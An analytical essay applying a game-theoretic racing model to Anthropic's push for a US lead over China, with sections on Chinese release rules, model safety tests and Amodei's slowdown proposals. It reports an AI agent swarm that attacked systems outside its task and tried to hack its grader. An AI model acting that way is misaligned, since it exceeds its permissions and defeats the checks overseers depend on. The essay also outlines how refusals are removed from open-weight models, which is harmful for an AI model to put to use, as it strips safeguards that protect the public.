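In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented a simple model of such a contest. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

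A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The trailing team can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so its own AI would be safe with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to gamble as long as

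s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. But if the enmity also doubles, to 1, the safety level falls back to 0.4 and the chance of disaster returns to 60%.

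The model supports Anthropic's claim that a longer lead helps, provided that the measures used to get it don't make the rival much more hostile. The enmity in the formula is the trailing team's, because the leader's safety depends on whether that team will gamble. Here, that means how much China would mind an American victory. Anthropic's measures could well increase this enmity, since Anthropic wants a lead partly to give Washington leverage over Beijing. A DeepSeek researcher has already compared Anthropic's control of the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

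Nobody has measured this enmity, and the model has no unit of time, so it can't show whether a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough. The model also has a finish line and one winner, and Anthropic rejects that description of the real contest.

The model also assumes that both teams understand the danger. A trailing team that thought AI was harmless would see no danger in dropping every precaution. To stay ahead of it, the leader could set a safety level no higher than Δ, the same limit as against the most hostile rival in the model. This gives some support to the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that sceptics of AI risk and China both need to become "properly scared". If he is right, persuading Chinese leaders that AI is dangerous might do as much for safety as several more months of lead.

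### When the teams cannot see each other's ability

Jeffrey Ding cites the same model against Anthropic. In a ChinAI footnote, he writes that he is not convinced a large American lead "necessarily produces safer outcomes". He quotes a passage about a version of the model in which each team knows only its own ability.

That passage concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's ability at random from between 0 and μ. Dropping all precautions is worth one point, so when μ is large, ability matters much more than risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ = 5. In this version only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

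The quotation therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic, but another result from the same version supports Ding better. With two teams, the leader's safety level is x / (1 + e), where x is its own ability. The formula leaves out the distance to the other team because the leader can't see it. A company that didn't know the size of its lead would gain no confidence from a large one.

Real labs have only partial knowledge of their rivals' abilities. Governments and private testers publish estimates of how far released Chinese models trail American ones, but each country knows little about the other's unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance is always safest in their model. For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 2, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's ability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both know everything. They add that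 secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, an effect the model leaves out.

### Competition between American companies

In the model, the leader's safety depends on the team in second place, and Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

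Armstrong and colleagues give every pair of teams the same enmity, but note that it could vary. The leader would then have to satisfy s ≤ Δ/e for each rival separately. Suppose an American competitor is 0.1 behind and has an enmity of 0.2, while a Chinese one is 0.3 behind and has an enmity of 0.9. The leader's safety level could be as high as 0.5 against the American competitor but only 0.33 against the Chinese one, so its limit is 0.33. If chip controls doubled the lead over the Chinese lab, the limit against that lab would rise to 0.67, but the leader would still be limited to 0.5 by the American competitor.

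These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A longer lead over China makes the leading company safer only until its American competitors become a greater threat to it than China. After that, the companies need a common rule or an agreement to slow down. The 2028 paper mentions pressure on "private AI firms in the US and China", but attributes it to Chinese labs catching up and doesn't discuss the pressure American companies put on one another.

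### Safety tests of Chinese models

Anthropic also thinks American labs are more careful than Chinese ones, and cites three pieces of evidence. In 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs published any safety evaluation results, and none disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to CBRN weapons far more often than leading American models did.

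The first figure counts only what labs published, and a lab may run tests without publishing them. The second comes from one jailbreaking technique, used on a model that was about a year old when Anthropic cited the figure. It measures how well the model's refusals held up under that attack, so it doesn't show how often the model would help someone who simply asked.

Another problem with comparing open and closed models is that some of the difference between them can come from filters. A tester who runs a downloaded model meets only the refusals its developer trained into it, while a request to a paid service may also pass through the company's filters. The difference still matters for safety, because criminals would face it too.

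The Kimi K2.5 assessment suggests that the gap lasted into 2026. There is less evidence about its successor, Kimi K3. The British and American hacking tests in July don't measure the gap, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. If David Sacks was right that K3 fixed security bugs American models refused to work on, K3 refuses less than they do, but in that case their refusals hindered defensive work.

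### What China requires before release

The 2028 paper doesn't mention that Chinese companies face rules before release. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes the main chatbots.

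A technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Other risks include discrimination, unfair business practices, and violations of people's privacy and other rights. A company must compile a bank of questions that its model should refuse, and show that the model refuses at least 95% of them. It must also check that the model doesn't refuse too many harmless questions.

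The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to that public, so a lab could train a very capable model and use it internally without filing. The filing process also focuses on what a model says, and is much less strict about whether it could help build a biological weapon, break into a power company or evade its developer's control.

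Mandatory filing helps explain how a lab can test its models and publish nothing, because it reports to the regulator instead. Filing also lets Beijing stop a release, a power the government could choose to use against more dangerous abilities. But a Chinese model that reliably refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown may still help a foreign user with malware.

### Why users can remove safeguards from open models

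A company that sells access to a closed model can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also watch how customers use the service, filter what they send and ban their accounts. These additional safeguards disappear when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because the developer can't see what they ask.

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them to remove its trained refusals. One method is to train the model a little further on examples in which it complies with requests it would normally refuse. This takes far less data and computing than the original training because the model already has the skills and only has to stop refusing. Another method, which needs no further training, is to compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the signal associated with refusing, and alter the weights to cancel it. The developer cannot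 recall or repair copies that other people hold.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it new abilities, so the danger depends on how capable the model already was. Developers can also leave some dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder for a user to reverse than refusals. The same applies to American models with open weights, but Chinese labs have released more of the most capable open models.

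A longer lead gives defenders more time to prepare, which is a better safety argument for Anthropic than the one about pressure on companies. If Chinese labs reach a dangerous ability 18 months after American ones and then release the weights, defenders have had 18 months, compared with six if the lead is six months. The argument doesn't depend on American companies becoming more careful because they are ahead. It fails if nobody uses the time, or if an American company releases a comparable open model first.

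### The safety critics

Anthropic's critics in the AI safety movement mostly accept that advanced AI is dangerous, but they doubt that American companies will use a lead to be more cautious. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

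Smith also quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making sure such an AI does what its developers intend) and was not clearly on track to find one. If he is right, a two-year lead gives the companies at most two years to look for a plan, and much less if they use the lead to build superintelligence sooner.

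Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factors such as manufacturing and alliances. He raised the question about Amodei's September essay, which at least warns about loss of control. The criticism applies more strongly to the 2028 paper, which never mentions the loss of human control and assumes that the country that builds the best AI will command it.

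The critics also think that talk of a race makes everyone develop AI faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the influence of a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The commission warned about China's progress and called for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. These proposals would have sped up American AI as well as slowing China's. Anthropic mostly asks for measures that would slow China's AI development, but an argument about falling behind China can also be used to justify speeding up America's.

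In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, applies the criticism to Anthropic itself. He says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that this draws other companies into both races. "Race to the top" is Amodei's phrase for good practices spreading through competition. When a recruit chooses Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice.

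In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes part of the criticism. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason for Anthropic not to insist on being first. No one can directly measure how much Anthropic has sped up its competitors, since they had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway.

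On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement says that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signatories want AI development to go faster, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of agreement about the right pace.

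### Amodei's case for slowing down

Four months after the 2028 paper, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He thought this process could move too fast for people to control the results.

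The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged similar but less severe incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

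These incidents happened in American companies while the United States was several months ahead, so a lead of that size was not enough to make American AI safe. A longer lead might still have helped by giving the companies time to be more careful.

Amodei thinks slowing down has become worthwhile because researchers can now study the dangers in existing models. In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk.

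He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

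The second step addresses competition among American companies, which the 2028 paper left out. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made commitments, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

Amodei's essay presents China both as a partner in the third step and as the reason for not slowing too much. It also urges the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In the terms of the racing model, Amodei was trying both to lengthen the US lead and to reduce enmity, and Beijing's first response suggested he was having trouble reducing enmity.

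### The six-week delay

In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators, and limits the pace of progress. He also backs the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, three bills on chips and chipmaking machines.

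Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work that includes alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

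The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the model behind this estimate probably underestimates the effect slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. The delay could still hurt Anthropic commercially, because a competitor may release its next model first, but that harm doesn't measure how much time society gains.

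A waiting period would do more. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. If it continued this as AI took over the research, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it would apply to every small improvement from January 2027.

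### Whether the essays fit the 2028 paper

The essays and the 2028 paper both oppose selling advanced chips to China, support talks on safety, and treat a lead as useful for caution. The essays also explain what American companies should do with the time a lead gives them, which the paper did not. Amodei wants one or two extra years for safety work, which matches the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

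A 12-month lead would be gone if American labs slowed down enough to lose a year while Chinese labs kept their pace. The lead in 2026 was only about five to nine months, so the United States could not yet give up the year or two that Amodei wanted without falling behind, unless China slowed down too, either by agreement or because its labs had fewer American advances to copy.

The two plans conflict more directly over AI that improves AI. In the 2028 paper, this process helps the lead compound. By September, Amodei thought companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A waiting period would weaken the process's effect on the lead, so the lead would depend more on chip controls.

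In its May paper, Anthropic predicted "a period of great acceleration" and gave this as a reason to secure a lead quickly. By September, Amodei was citing the acceleration as a reason to slow down. He says it began after the paper came out, so he could reasonably have changed his mind, even though Anthropic had predicted it.

### The objection that slowing down helps China

Other critics think Amodei's plan goes too far. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who had insisted in a series of social media posts that week that winning was important. If China keeps going while American companies hold back, the American lead shrinks, which would be bad for the reasons Anthropic itself gives in its warnings about the CCP.

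According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, likewise argues that a slowdown of about a month would not risk the lead, so the first stage would need only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to agree. StanislavKrym noted in a reply that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, reached a level on Epoch AI's index that an American model had first passed six months earlier.

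The objection becomes more serious as the delay gets longer. A delay of two or three days would use up 1 or 2% of a lead of five to nine months. If only American companies adopted a 60-to-90-day waiting period, the longer of the two delays Lifland estimates would use up between two-fifths of the lead and all of it. A delay of a year or two would leave the United States well behind, unless China also slowed down or the lead had first grown to the length Anthropic wants.

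Lifland thinks even a year or two is far too little. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any likely American lead, and that the United States therefore needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and would resume competing only if negotiations failed and the CCP was determined to race. Chip controls would then be one way to gain time.

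Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI progress, and to drop the threat in return for a mutual deal. This would use the American lead differently from the way Anthropic's paper describes, because the United States would have to be willing to stop extending its lead.
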